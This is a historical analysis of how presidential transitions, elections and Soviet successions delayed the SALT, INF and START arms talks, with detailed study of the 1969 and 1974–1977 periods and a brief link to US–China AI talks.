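# Leadership changes, elections and lost time in US–Soviet arms control and US–China AI talks

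## How a change of leader delays arms talks, and how to count the delay

From November 1969 to July 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on their nuclear weapons, with long interruptions. Most of the negotiating took place in three sets of talks. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) mostly set ceilings on strategic weapons, the missiles and bombers with which each country could strike the other's homeland. The talks on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF) covered shorter-range missiles, chiefly those that threatened Europe. The Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START) aimed to cut the number of strategic weapons. Five American presidents and four Soviet leaders oversaw these negotiations, which often slowed or stopped when either country changed leaders or an American election approached. The talks on artificial intelligence that the United States and China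 began in 2024 could be delayed in the same way, since a new American president took office less than a year after they opened.

### Miller's lost year

The Harvard security scholar Steven Miller's rule of thumb for the American share of this delay, in *Politics over Promise* (1984), is that "roughly a year is lost" each time one administration hands over to the next. He was writing a few months after the Soviet Union suspended both the INF talks and START. The theorists who made the first full case for arms control, around 1961, had worried about whether anyone could verify Soviet compliance and whether Moscow would bargain seriously. Miller thought events had largely settled both worries, yet the treaties still disappointed. He put much of the blame on politics inside the United States, and elections were a large part of that.

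The trouble, on his account, starts with the campaign, when each party attacks the other's approach to the Soviets, often with unsubstantiated charges. In 1980 Jimmy Carter portrayed Ronald Reagan as a warmonger, and Reagan accused Carter of weakness. As the 1984 race began, Republicans were warning that Moscow would wait in the hope that a Democrat would be easier to deal with. That charge was partisan, but a government that expects better terms from the next president does have a reason to wait.

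A president who feels exposed on the issue may then back away from the talks himself. Gerald Ford did so in 1976, when Reagan was challenging him for the Republican nomination. He stopped using the word "détente", the term then used for easing tension with Moscow, and put a nearly finished SALT II on hold, a decision he later regretted. Election pressure can also favor an agreement, as Miller conceded. In 1972 Richard Nixon, under attack over Vietnam, wanted to look like a peacemaker, and the first SALT agreement helped him do so.

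If the election brings in a new government, the transition proper begins. Miller listed four tasks for the newcomers: get over the instinct to repudiate whatever their predecessors did, study the issues afresh, organise the machinery of policy (which includes filling the posts), and settle on their own positions. This takes the better part of a year, even though the weapons, the files and many of the permanent officials are the same as before. That is partly because, as Miller also described, an American position has to be negotiated among the White House, the State Department, the various parts of the Pentagon and, in those years, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Carter remarked that SALT II took as much bargaining at home as it did with the Soviets. A new administration has to reopen that domestic bargaining, with new people, before it can resume talks abroad.

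Miller claims that the election year and the year of transition together may make as many as two years in every four bad for arms control. This is an upper limit, since a president who wins a second term brings no transition, and talks might suffer in an election year without stopping altogether.

Miller's estimate of one lost year also rests on only three transitions, those of Nixon in 1969, Carter in 1977 and Reagan in 1981. Nixon's government took 301 days from his inauguration to its first SALT session. Reagan's took 314 days to open formal INF talks and 525 to open START. "Roughly a year" is a fair but loose summary of those numbers. It fits Carter's case badly. His team tried to avoid delay and had a new proposal ready by March 1977, but the proposal departed so far from the earlier bargaining that it disrupted the talks. Miller's figure thus combines months without meetings and months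 in which one side pressed an offer that the other would not accept. It also leaves out the Soviet side. Miller considered only American politics because, he noted, little was known about the politics of arms control in Moscow. When he wrote, the Soviet Union had just gained its second new leader in fifteen months.

He thought the lost year was not entirely wasted. He wrote that it is probably preferable for a new administration to be careful as it forms its policy, and that the domestic obstacles that deny the United States good agreements also protect it from bad ones. Some reviews are more useful than others, regardless of how long they last. The review that George H. W. Bush held before reopening START in 1989 achieved only a modest amount for the several months it took. According to his statement in the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, his new instructions reaffirmed much of the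 treaty text that Reagan's negotiators had already agreed. He also proposed some changes and reserved the right to propose more.

Weapons programmes continue while negotiators wait, which counts against the case for caution. Between 1972 and 1979, while SALT II was being negotiated, both arsenals changed so much that some of the hardest issues at the end had not been in view at the start. Miller named cruise missiles, the Soviet Backfire bomber and heavy missiles with several warheads each. A treaty that comes a year late may have to cover more than one signed on time, and by then each side may have built weapons that it does not want to give up.

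### The talks and the leaders

The table gives as few dates as possible. The dates for the strategic talks come mostly from *Strategic Nuclear Weapons*, an archived US government chronology, and those for the INF talks from a chronology kept by the Federation of American Scientists, a research group on arms and security.

| Talks | Opened | Main events and breaks | Result | US presidents | Soviet leaders |
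|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I | 17 November 1969 | Sessions alternated among Helsinki, Vienna and Geneva | Two agreements, 26 May 1972 | Nixon | Brezhnev |
| SALT II | November 1972 | Outline agreed at Vladivostok, 24 November 1974 | Treaty, 18 June 1979; never ratified | Nixon, Ford, Carter | Brezhnev |
| INF | Preliminary talks October 1980; formal talks 30 November 1981 | Recess from early 1981 to the formal opening; Soviet walkout 23 November 1983; resumption 12 March 1985 | Treaty, 8 December 1987 | Carter, Reagan | Brezhnev, Andropov, Chernenko, Gorbachev |
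| START | 29 June 1982 | Soviet suspension 8 December 1983; resumption 12 March 1985; break from November 1988 to June 1989 | Treaty, 31 July 1991 | Reagan, Bush | Brezhnev, Andropov, Chernenko, Gorbachev |

American presidents took office on 20 January after an election, a date both Moscow and Washington knew in advance, except for Ford, who succeeded when Nixon resigned in August 1974. Soviet leaders changed without notice. Leonid Brezhnev led the Communist Party until he died on 10 November 1982. *Persons*, the Office of the Historian's list of officials in the State Department's published records, lists Yuri Andropov as leader from 12 November 1982 to 9 February 1984, Konstantin Chernenko from then until March 1985, and Mikhail Gorbachev after that. Brezhnev was in power for the whole of SALT, so any delay to SALT from a change of leader began on the American side. In the INF talks and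 START, such a delay could have begun on either side.

### Three counts

People who say that a change of leader "cost" the talks a certain number of months may have any of three quantities in mind.

The *talks gap* is calendar time without a negotiating session. One can count it from the last session before the break or from the day the new leader takes office. For the START break of 1988–1989, the first method gives about seven months and the second gives five. Either method works as long as the reader knows which one is used.

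*Review time* is the part of the gap that ends when the new government says it is ready to negotiate. It measures how long the government spent on its policy review, the formal re-examination of its predecessor's positions. It excludes later delays, such as those caused by a quarrel over the agenda or the other side's refusal to attend.

*Attributable delay* is the part of the gap that would not have occurred if the same leader had stayed in office. It is the only one of the three that measures the effect of changing leaders.

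An invented case shows how much they can differ. A president takes office on 20 January. Under the old president, the two delegations had agreed to meet next on 20 March. The new president cancels that meeting and orders a review, and on 20 June the government announces that it is ready to talk. The next day, fighting unrelated to the election breaks out on a distant border. The other side keeps its delegation at home in protest, and the delegations do not meet until 20 November.

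The talks gap is ten months, from January to November, and the review time is five, from January to June. The attributable delay is the part of the gap that would not have occurred if the old president had stayed in office. The delegations would not have met before 20 March, the date they had chosen, and the fighting would have kept them apart from June to November whoever was president. Those two periods total seven months, so the new president delayed the talks by three. Ten, five or three months could each be accurately reported as the length of the delay.

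In this case the review lasted longer than the delay it caused, because no meeting was due in its first two months. The delay attributable to a change of leader can also be longer than the review. A government that rushes out a proposal with almost no review may offend the other side, which then stays away from the talks for a long time. A change of leader may also save time, if the new leader ends a gap in talks that the old one would have prolonged.

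All three counts measure time between sessions, so they leave out delays that occur while talks continue. Delegations can meet on schedule for months without making progress because a new leader has rejected the old terms. Something similar happened under Carter.

### What would have happened anyway

The first two counts require only dates. Attributable delay requires a counterfactual, a judgement about how events would have gone had one thing been different, and nobody can observe that. Talks stop for many reasons, often overlapping, so we can't simply attribute the whole gap to the new leader. For example, according to the encyclopedia entry *SALT Treaties*, the two governments planned to open the SALT talks at a summit in September 1968. The Soviet-led occupation of Czechoslovakia in August wrecked that plan, and after the November election the talks had to wait for Nixon's review. The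 delay of about a year had two successive causes, and the second began before anyone could learn how long the first would have lasted.

The break of 1983–1985 shows that comparing the dates of leaders and negotiating sessions can mislead, because a gap that looks like the result of a succession may have started for another reason. The Soviet delegation walked out of the INF talks when the first new American missiles arrived in Europe, and Moscow gave the missiles as its reason. Andropov died eleven weeks later. The U.S. Department of Defense records no INF negotiations in 1984, a year that Chernenko led for all but its first weeks.

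The phrase "had the same leader stayed" can't always be taken literally, since Brezhnev was dead and the US Constitution barred Reagan from a third term. For such cases, the sensible reading is that the old government's policy continued, carried out by much the same people. Even where the old leader could have stayed, what would have happened is uncertain. Had Carter won in 1980, he would have faced a Senate reluctant to approve SALT II and a Soviet army in Afghanistan, and his second term might well have had a gap in talks too.

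The best evidence that a change of leader delayed talks is an agreed meeting date that the new government then postponed. The START talks in 1989 come close to this. The two sides had tentatively agreed to resume in February, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *START Talks to Resume June 19; U.S. Reserves Option to Change Position* (1989), but Bush ordered a delay, giving as his reason that his government needed to reassess its policy. The Soviets were eager to start and waited for him to finish. This supports attributing about four months of the seven-month gap in the talks to the change of president. The attribution is weaker because the February date was tentative, and a tentative date can slip under any president.

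Comparing leaders can help estimate the delay where no such date exists. The *Preface* to the State Department Office of the Historian's SALT II documents says that Ford accepted the existing American position when he took over from Nixon. Within four months he and Brezhnev had agreed the outline of a treaty at Vladivostok. Carter inherited the same negotiation but spoke of "wiping the slate clean". So a change of president does not by itself stop talks, and much depends on whether the successor adopts the existing position. The comparison is imperfect, because Ford came from Nixon's party and kept Henry Kissinger, who had run the negotiation for Nixon. That continuity may explain why Ford avoided the lost year.

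Participants' testimony is much stronger evidence of their own government's intentions than of what the talks would have achieved. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator in SALT I, wrote in his memoirs that the Nixon administration's first impulse was to slow the momentum towards talks, and Miller relied on him for this point. Smith was describing his own government's intentions, and the admission did not flatter it. In 1989 Max Kampelman, who had been Reagan's chief arms negotiator, predicted that the two sides could complete a START treaty within a few months. He had an obvious interest in the work he had left behind. The treaty took until July 1991, but Bush's team negotiated it with its own instructions and after its own review, so the later date does not prove Kampelman wrong, and it cannot be used to measure the delay caused by the change of president.

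## From Johnson to Nixon: the late start of SALT, 1968–1969

In January 1967 Lyndon Johnson wrote to Aleksei Kosygin, the Soviet head of government, to propose talks on strategic weapons. Kosygin agreed in principle five weeks later, but no talks followed. When the two men met at Glassboro, New Jersey, that June, Johnson repeatedly raised the subject, but Kosygin would not pursue it. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger 2016) gives two reasons: Kosygin had no authority to bargain from the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, and the Soviet leaders wanted to negotiate only after their missile force had caught up with the American one. Kosygin gave a firm yes in June 1968, seventeen months after Johnson's letter. Neither country changed leaders in that time, so long delays could happen without an election or a succession.

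The two governments announced the talks on 1 July 1968, the day they signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), an agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. According to the Office of the Historian's *Summary* of Johnson's dealings with Moscow, the Soviet leaders invited him on 19 August to visit Leningrad in early October, and Kosygin proposed the next day that the delegations begin work in Geneva on 30 September. The encyclopedia entry that has the talks opening at a September summit seems to merge these two plans. The White House planned to announce the summit on 21 August, but on the night of the 20th, Soviet and allied troops entered Czechoslovakia to end the reforms of its Communist government. Washington postponed the announcement, and the Geneva talks never opened.

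### Johnson's last attempt

In September Johnson had his advisers sound out the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, about a summit, and Moscow responded positively. Nixon's victory in November made a meeting harder to arrange, but it also gave both sides a reason to hurry. On 14 November Johnson's national security adviser, Walt Rostow, reported that Moscow was eager to go ahead, partly to avoid a long delay under the next administration (*Information Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant (Rostow) to President Johnson*, 1968). Clark Clifford, the secretary of defense, also worried about a delay. At the White House later that month, he called the preparation for the missile talks the best he had seen and warned that under Nixon "it could be a year" before the government got back to the same point (Office of the Historian, *Notes on Foreign Policy Meeting*), and SALT opened about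 a year later.

In late November, Johnson told Nixon in *Memorandum From President Johnson to President-elect Nixon* that every agency, from the arms controllers to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, agreed on a negotiating position. He proposed to meet the Soviets to present it, receive theirs and state some general principles, leaving the rest to the new administration. He also argued that time was running out for the NPT and that starting missile talks early would help the governments of Japan, West Germany, Israel and India get the treaty through their parliaments. Nixon replied on 2 December that he would not attend the meeting but would send Robert Murphy, his liaison with Johnson's White House, as an observer.

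Nixon's team was blunter with the Soviets. By 11 December the Soviets knew that he "seriously objected" to the meeting. A week later Kissinger, his choice for national security adviser, told a Soviet embassy official that a summit before the inauguration could only be "propaganda to embarrass the new Administration". By then the dates the Johnson administration had in mind, 16 and 17 December, had passed.

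Nixon's objection was one of several obstacles to a summit. The Kremlin never gave a firm answer on the dates. Charles Bohlen, a senior Soviet specialist at the State Department, thought a summit would make the United States appear to condone the invasion. Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador, expected little from a summit beyond an agreement on principles for the missile talks (Office of the Historian, *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, 1968). A summit might not have saved much time anyway, because Nixon would have taken over after the opening exchange, and he wanted his own review.

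### The 301 days

When Nixon took office, Johnson's position was ready to use. Rostow also understood from Dobrynin that the Soviets had finished their staff work and had a bargaining paper to hand over. Nixon set Johnson's position aside and started again.

The first few weeks would have been slow under any president, because Dobrynin had fallen ill in Moscow and entered a sanitarium on 7 January. According to Nixon's assistant Robert Ellsworth, in *Notes From Lunch Between the Assistant to the President (Ellsworth)*, the Soviet embassy expected him back around 10 February. When Nixon received him on 17 February, Dobrynin was surprised to learn that the start of the talks would depend on political progress elsewhere. Nixon had told his own government that month that the decision on when to begin need not depend on the technical review alone and could wait on events in Vietnam and the Middle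 East. This policy of making progress on one issue conditional on Soviet help with others was called *linkage*.

The technical review went ahead as National Security Study Memorandum 28 (NSSM 28). It set out the kinds of limits the United States might propose, how well American intelligence could check Soviet compliance with each, and how each would affect the balance of forces.

Two new weapons caused much of the reviewers' difficulty. A missile with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs) carries several warheads and sends each to a different target. An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) shoots down incoming warheads. An attacker can overwhelm an ABM defence with MIRVs, so the American case for MIRVs rested largely on the Soviet ABM system around Moscow. A treaty banning ABMs would have weakened that case. Nixon wanted both weapons. He announced an ABM programme called Safeguard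 on 14 March and fought for it until August, when an amendment to stop it failed in Congress by one vote. The Office of the Historian lists MIRVs, ABMs and the heavy Soviet missile known as the SS-9 as the obstacles during the nine months of preparation.

Officials were still arguing about these weapons in June. On 14 May Gerard Smith, head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and of the future delegation, had circulated a plan called "Stop Where We Are", which would have frozen both sides' strategic deployments and banned MIRVs. The Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Review Group Meeting* record the agencies' disagreement over it about five weeks later. The Joint Chiefs' representative objected that a MIRV ban meant controlling technology, which he thought neither feasible nor desirable. Smith replied that arms control made no sense if it left technology alone. A CIA official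 thought such a broad freeze would be the easiest option to verify, because any test or construction would arouse suspicion. One of Kissinger's staff worried that if the United States had stopped all its own programmes, every ambiguous Soviet test would alarm it. Kissinger, who chaired the meeting, said officials would have to turn the options into negotiating packages for a National Security Council meeting on 25 June, and he wanted the packages to cover verification more fully.

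Several papers in the Office of the Historian's *Establishment of the Kissinger–Dobrynin Channel; Dialogue on the Middle East* (2006) indicate that the State Department had hoped to move sooner. On 5 May Thompson, by now back in Washington, told Dobrynin that the new secretary of state, William Rogers, hoped to discuss a date and place with him before leaving for Asia the next week. But when Rogers met Dobrynin on 8 May, he would say only "early summer" and put off the details until after his seventeen-day trip. That same day Kissinger sent Nixon the record of Thompson's conversation and noted that it had taken place before the president decided how to proceed. The timing suggests that the White House held Rogers back, though Kissinger's note does not prove it.

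Washington made its offer in June and Moscow accepted in October. Counting from 11 June to 20 October, the gap was 131 days.

| Stage | From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| US review, up to the offer of talks | 20 January | 11 June | 142 |
| Soviet response | 11 June | 20 October | 131 |
| Arrangements for the first session | 20 October | 17 November | 28 |
| Whole gap | 20 January | 17 November | 301 |

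The two middle dates are less certain than the first and last, but the split does not depend heavily on them. Any pair of days in June and October gives a review of 132 to 161 days and a Soviet response of 93 to 152 days.

The review took 142 days, but American preparations were still far from complete when it ended. In July Nixon told Smith to use the opening phase of the talks to explore Soviet intentions, without proposing the full range of agreements that Washington might consider. Kieninger found that the administration still had no coherent position in March 1970.

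### Study, leverage or Soviet hesitation

On 5 May Thompson gave Dobrynin the official explanation that the president liked to have several options explored in depth, which took time. The review involved real work, and a new president had good reason to do it. Before giving up a weapon, a government needs to know whether it could catch the other side cheating, and in 1969 American officials disagreed about how much their satellites and radars could detect. Johnson's agreed position was also less solid than his memorandum suggested, because the Joint Chiefs had approved it only after the first MIRV test and it settled nothing about MIRVs.

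Nixon could have let the delegations meet while his administration studied the issues. The Americans could have presented Johnson's opening position or simply listened to the Soviet one, and Nixon eventually did something similar. The first session in Helsinki, from 17 November to 22 December, was exploratory, and the American delegation attended it without a settled policy on the hardest questions. If the talks had required a finished study, they could not have started until the following spring at the earliest. The need for study therefore explains some caution about what to propose, but it explains the months without a meeting much less well.

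There is stronger evidence for the early months that Nixon deliberately used delay as leverage. His February instruction expressly allowed the talks to wait for political reasons, well before the agencies had produced their options. He then told the Soviet ambassador much the same thing in person. This fits with Garrity and Mahan's description of SALT, in *Nixon and Arms Control*, as a tactical ingredient in his wider strategy towards Moscow, and with Smith's admission that the administration at first wanted to slow things down. In October 1969 Kissinger complained that a halt to MIRV testing would cut across "that other game we are playing". Kieninger takes this to mean the link between SALT and Vietnam.

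It is harder to say how many days of delay linkage caused. In May, Rogers was already talking of starting in early summer, and Washington made its offer in June with no settlement in sight in either Vietnam or the Middle East. If Nixon was withholding the talks to get Soviet help with those conflicts, he offered them without getting it. He was probably asking for too much, since Moscow supplied North Vietnam with arms but had limited influence over how Hanoi negotiated. Linkage may have caused some weeks of the delay or most of the 142 days. The technical review was running at the same time, so the two reasons for waiting are very hard to separate.

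Soviet hesitation explains little of the delay before June. Moscow had been eager for talks in November, and on 8 May Dobrynin told Rogers that the important thing was to fix an opening date. But three days earlier he had told Thompson that his government had ordered him more than a month before not to raise the subject himself, because it was annoyed by American press reports that economic trouble had made it desperate for talks. He had once expected the two sides to reach agreement but no longer did. He said the delay and the American charge that the Soviets were building for a first strike had created "great suspicion and distrust" in Moscow. He could understand a thorough review himself but had failed to persuade his superiors.

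Dobrynin wanted a date for the talks, so he had an incentive to exaggerate the harm done by waiting. But he made this complaint about a month before Washington made any offer, so he can't have been excusing a slow Soviet reply. Delay itself also didn't cause everything he described. The charge about a first strike was part of the public debate over Safeguard, which the administration defended by pointing to the Soviet SS-9 missile.

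It is less clear why Moscow then took four months to answer. Distrust alone may explain the delay. Dobrynin also told Thompson that on his trips home he had to win over a majority of the Politburo, whose agenda might run to sixty items. The Soviet Union was also occupied with a border dispute with China that year. And until August, the Soviets could hope that Congress would reject Safeguard without any Soviet concession. That would have been a sensible reason to wait, but these documents do not show that anyone in Moscow reasoned this way.

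The delay attributable to the change of president depends on when the talks would have begun had Johnson's policy continued. Washington had a position in November 1968 and Moscow said it was ready, so an opening early in 1969 was plausible, provided the allies would accept one so soon after the invasion. If so, the change of president caused nearly all of the 142 days of review. It may also have caused the Soviet delay, if the review had made Moscow suspicious. Even if Moscow had other reasons for the delay, talks that had begun in Geneva in the winter would not have needed a Soviet decision in the summer to start. A fair range is therefore about five to ten months. The low figure assumes that whatever held the Soviets back from June to October would have interrupted talks already in progress.

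### What the delay cost

The most serious claim about the harm done by the delay concerns MIRVs, because the chance to ban them was closing. Satellites and radar could observe test flights, but nobody could tell from outside how many warheads a missile in its silo carried. The two sides could so have policed a ban on testing from a distance, but only if they agreed on it before either had tested enough to rely on the weapon. After that, a ban would have required inspectors at missile bases, and the Soviet Union refused to admit them.

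The United States first tested a MIRV on 16 August 1968, four days before the invasion of Czechoslovakia. By the middle of June 1969 it had made seven MIRV test flights with its Minuteman missile and planned 21 more over the next twelve months. If those flights were evenly spaced, about nine would have taken place before the Helsinki session opened, for a total of 16 out of 28. This estimate from the schedule suggests that the Minuteman tests went from a quarter done to more than half done while Washington waited for Moscow's answer and the session that followed. Testing ended successfully in the summer of 1970.

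Kieninger regards the first months of Nixon's presidency as a unique opportunity to stop this race. Senator Edward Brooke urged Nixon in April 1969 to propose a moratorium on MIRV tests, and in June 45 members of Congress warned about what would follow once testing was complete. Raymond Garthoff, who worked on the State Department's arms control proposals under Johnson, has argued that Johnson and his secretary of state, Dean Rusk, would have been willing to propose a complete ban on MIRVs and ABMs if the talks had opened in the autumn of 1968.

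The later consequences were large. In 1969 Smith's agency calculated that 400 SS-9s with eight accurate warheads each could send 3,200 warheads against the American Minuteman force. The Soviet Union began testing MIRVs in 1973 and deploying them in 1974, and then added about 500 warheads a year to its land-based missiles. By April 1973 Kissinger was warning Nixon that unlimited MIRV deployment could eventually leave the United States at a disadvantage.

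One counterargument is that an earlier start would not have produced a MIRV ban, because neither government wanted one. American reluctance is well documented. Kissinger advised Nixon in May 1969 that a moratorium would tie his hands. Nixon said in October that MIRVs were the one issue on which he really wanted to hold the line, and he did not let his delegation raise them in Helsinki. The Soviets did not raise them there either. Under pressure from Congress, Nixon's government proposed a ban in April 1970, but it demanded on-site inspection so that Moscow would refuse, and it left production unrestricted. The Soviets countered with a ban on production and deployment that permitted testing, the stage at which they were furthest behind.

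The case is weaker on the Soviet side. Smith suspected that the Soviet delegation kept quiet in Helsinki because it expected public and congressional pressure to make the Americans speak first. Moscow was pressing for tight limits on ABMs, which many observers thought would lead to a ban on MIRVs. Nobody made the Soviets a serious offer while a ban on tests could still have worked, so their willingness was never tested.

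Still, judging by the reply, the 301-day delay itself probably made little difference on this issue. If Nixon had opened talks in February 1969, he would have protected MIRVs just as he did in November. The change of president may have mattered more, because the policy changed with it. A government that continued Johnson's policy might have offered a ban, although the evidence for this is thin. Garthoff was judging what two men would have done in talks that never took place. Johnson had authorised the MIRV programme in 1965, and Clifford opposed a ban. On MIRVs, the instructions of August 1968 only told the delegation to refer any Soviet proposal for a halt back to Washington.

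The delay also allowed the Soviet missile force to keep growing. Clifford said in November 1968 that the United States still had substantial nuclear superiority and would stay ahead under a freeze. The 1972 agreement permitted the Soviet Union 1,607 launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles and the United States 1,054. An earlier freeze would have given the United States a better ratio. But the Soviets had put off talks in 1967 until they could catch up, so they would probably have rejected a freeze that kept them behind.

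## Ford's election year and Carter's new proposal, 1974–1977

The 1972 agreement, which allowed the Soviet Union more missiles, was due to expire in October 1977. Congress had attached Senator Henry Jackson's amendment, which required equal numbers in any later treaty. Nixon met Brezhnev in the summer of 1974, but by then Watergate had destroyed Nixon's authority at home, and the summit brought SALT II no closer. Nixon resigned on 9 August, and Ford and Brezhnev agreed on the Vladivostok outline 107 days later.

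The change of president may well have saved time, because Ford could make a difficult bargain and defend it in the Senate, which Nixon could not. Ford also took over quickly, and Kissinger went to Moscow in October. Brezhnev offered him a ten-year agreement that allowed the Soviet Union 2,400 launchers and the United States 2,200, counting land-based missiles, submarine missiles and heavy bombers together. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *SALT II*, a chapter of its official history, Kissinger told Ford that the extra 200 launchers would give Moscow no meaningful advantage, since American programmes came to only 1,976 launchers. He still recommended holding out for equality, because an unequal treaty could hurt Ford politically. Brezhnev accepted equal limits at Vladivostok. Each side could have 2,400 launchers, of which 1,320 could carry MIRVs. The two leaders meant to complete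 the treaty in 1975, and under the *Vladivostok Agreement* (1974) the delegations were to return to Geneva that January to write it.

Ford kept Kissinger, who was by then secretary of state, and most of the others who had worked on SALT. The Office of the Historian lists U. Alexis Johnson as chief of the SALT delegation and Fred Iklé as head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency from 1973 until 1977. James Schlesinger stayed on as secretary of defence for another fifteen months. Brezhnev therefore faced almost the same team under a new president. Ford studied SALT while the negotiations continued, and he held far more National Security Council meetings on it than Nixon had.

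### What Vladivostok left open

The outline left several questions for the delegations to settle, and two of them held up the treaty for years. One concerned cruise missiles, small pilotless aircraft that can fly low enough to escape radar on the way to a target. The Vladivostok terms counted missiles with a range above 600 kilometres against the ceiling if a bomber carried them. The Americans said this meant only ballistic missiles, and the Soviets said it included cruise missiles. In 1977 Carter gave the plausible explanation that nobody had discussed cruise missiles in detail at Vladivostok because nobody yet understood well what they could do.

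The Soviet Union had no comparable cruise missile programme. In August 1975 Dobrynin complained to Kissinger that the American position would leave the United States with "11,000 free warheads" on cruise missiles outside the ceiling. The Pentagon increasingly valued cruise missiles. Schlesinger wanted them for conventional war and small nuclear strikes as well as for getting through Soviet air defences, and he told Ford that the United States could not give the missiles up.

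The other dispute was over the Backfire, a new Soviet bomber. American officials feared that it could reach the United States on a one-way flight and wanted to count it as a strategic weapon. Moscow insisted that it was a medium-range aircraft. Brezhnev took the American disbelief personally, and Kissinger recalled that Brezhnev "exploded" over it when he met Ford at Helsinki in the summer of 1975. The American FB-111 bomber had similar performance, so counting the Backfire risked bringing American aircraft based in Europe into the treaty too. The Pentagon had concluded that the Backfire was best suited to targets near the Soviet border, and Schlesinger regarded it as a political problem.

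Both quarrels began before the election year. In August 1975, before the primaries, Ford told his advisers that "we made some progress but not a lot".

### Ford puts the treaty aside

Early in 1976 Ford still wanted a treaty. On 8 January his National Security Council chose an option the Pentagon favoured, which counted both the Backfire and cruise missiles carried by bombers. Kissinger protested that he had spent six months trying to get the Backfire counted and that Ford himself had heard the Soviets refuse. As Kissinger left for Moscow, Ford told him to be flexible, because "no agreement is the worst possibility". Donald Rumsfeld, who had replaced Schlesinger in November, answered that a bad agreement would be worse.

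Kissinger met Brezhnev in the Kremlin on 21 January 1976, according to the record in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, *SALT; Angola* (1976). The Soviet terms that emerged from the visit would have limited cruise missiles to a range of 600 kilometres, except for those on heavy bombers. They would have left the Backfire bomber out of the treaty, with Soviet assurances about what it could do. Kissinger recommended a compromise that would give the Backfire a separate limit in exchange for limits on cruise missiles aboard surface ships.

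On the same day in Washington, the Pentagon's own option collapsed. The Pentagon had offered to count ships that carried cruise missiles as part of a trade for counting the Backfire. But Admiral James Holloway, standing in for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Ford that the Navy had no programme to put such missiles on surface ships. Ford said he was "dumbfounded". Rumsfeld then proposed signing a treaty on everything else and leaving cruise missiles and the Backfire for later, with some interim restraints on both. Ford thought the Pentagon was being unreasonable and believed that agreement with Moscow was close on several points, but he accepted the plan. Kissinger passed it to Dobrynin in mid-February, Brezhnev rejected it in March, and progress stopped.

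Miller attributes the halt to Reagan's challenge. It is easy to reconstruct how the challenge influenced Ford, but harder to prove it. SALT II needed two-thirds of the Senate, and Rumsfeld had warned Ford that some concessions would make it impossible to ratify. To accept Kissinger's compromise, Ford would have had to overrule his secretary of defence and probably the Joint Chiefs. Reagan, who was running against Ford for the nomination and attacking him for weakness towards the Soviets, could then have used their objections against him.

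Ford's officials planned around the election. On 24 March Rumsfeld suggested that Ford and Brezhnev meet in January 1977 for "a summit without SALT". His office predicted in a memorandum that there would be no agreement until after the November vote. Ford had not lost interest altogether. *National Security Council Meeting on SALT*, a briefing paper by his national security adviser (Scowcroft, 1976), shows that the council was still due to consider alternatives on 21 July. But for the rest of the year the Americans offered only variations on their January and February proposals.

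Miller cites Ford's memoir, *A Time to Heal* (1979), as the source for his regret. The regret suggests that Ford thought he had a real choice, which counts against the view that the weapons disputes had left him none. It is weaker evidence that a treaty was within reach, because Ford wrote the book after losing the election, when his caution must have seemed to have gained him little.

The delegations kept meeting in Geneva throughout 1976, so there was almost no gap in the talks that year, but a Pentagon memorandum described their work as "the usual time-filling papers".

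### Carter's two proposals

Carter started quickly. Four days after his inauguration he ordered a review of the talks, according to the Digital Library of Georgia (1977). He issued a directive on them on 24 March, and on 28 March his secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, put proposals to the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, in Moscow. That was 67 days after the inauguration, compared with the 301 days Nixon had taken to open SALT.

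The Soviets wanted to finish the treaty that Ford and Brezhnev had outlined. Carter thought its ceilings were too high because they allowed most of what both sides already planned. Vance therefore brought two offers. Carter preferred the comprehensive proposal, which called for deep cuts and restricted new missiles. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Talks Between A.A.Gromyko and Cyrus Vance* (1977), a Soviet transcript, gives the proposal's text, and the table compares its main terms with those of Vladivostok.

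| Subject | Vladivostok, 1974 | Comprehensive proposal, 1977 |
|---|---|---|
| All launchers, each side | 2,400 | 1,800–2,000 |
| Launchers with MIRVs | 1,320 | 1,100–1,200 |
| Land-based missiles with MIRVs | No separate limit | 550 |
| Heavy missiles, which only the Soviets had in large numbers | No cut in the existing 308 | 150 |
| New types of land-based missile | Allowed | Banned |
| Cruise missiles | Disputed | Banned above 2,500 km; above 600 km, no aircraft but heavy bombers could carry them |
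| Backfire | Disputed | Not counted, if not deployed as a strategic weapon |

The proposed cut in launchers, of between 17 and 25 per cent, would have fallen mainly on the Soviet Union. Vance said that the United States had about 2,150 launchers, and American officials had put the Soviet total at about 2,500 when SALT II began. On those figures, a ceiling of 2,000 would have required the Americans to give up some 150 launchers and the Soviets some 500. The Soviets would also have lost half of their heavy missiles, the weapons that most worried the Pentagon. The Americans would have given up nothing under the limit of 550 on land-based missiles with MIRVs, because that was the number of Minuteman IIIs they had planned.

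In return, Washington offered to drop the M-X, a large new missile it had not yet built, and to stop insisting that the Backfire count towards the ceiling. Vance considered this fair. He admitted that the cut in launchers would hurt the Soviets more, but argued that the lower limit on MIRVs would hurt the Americans more because they were far ahead in fitting missiles with them.

The fallback offer kept the Vladivostok ceilings and postponed decisions on cruise missiles and the Backfire. The historian Matthew Oyos says it included a ten per cent cut, but the text Vance handed over has the original figures of 2,400 and 1,320. The offer was close to the plan Brezhnev had rejected a year earlier, but lacked even the interim restraints on cruise missiles that Ford had offered with that plan.

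Carter and his White House advisers kept close control of the comprehensive proposal. Miller, drawing on the journalist Strobe Talbott's history of the talks, writes that they excluded the agencies' permanent officials. Yet on 30 March Carter (1977), in *SALT Negotiations With the Soviet Union*, told reporters that the State Department, the secretary of defence, the Joint Chiefs and key members of Congress unanimously thought it a good and fair proposal. Both statements can be true, because the agencies could easily support an offer that asked so much of the Soviets, whether or not they had helped write it. Normal bargaining among the agencies would have been slower but would have given people who knew the earlier talks more chances to warn that Moscow would refuse.

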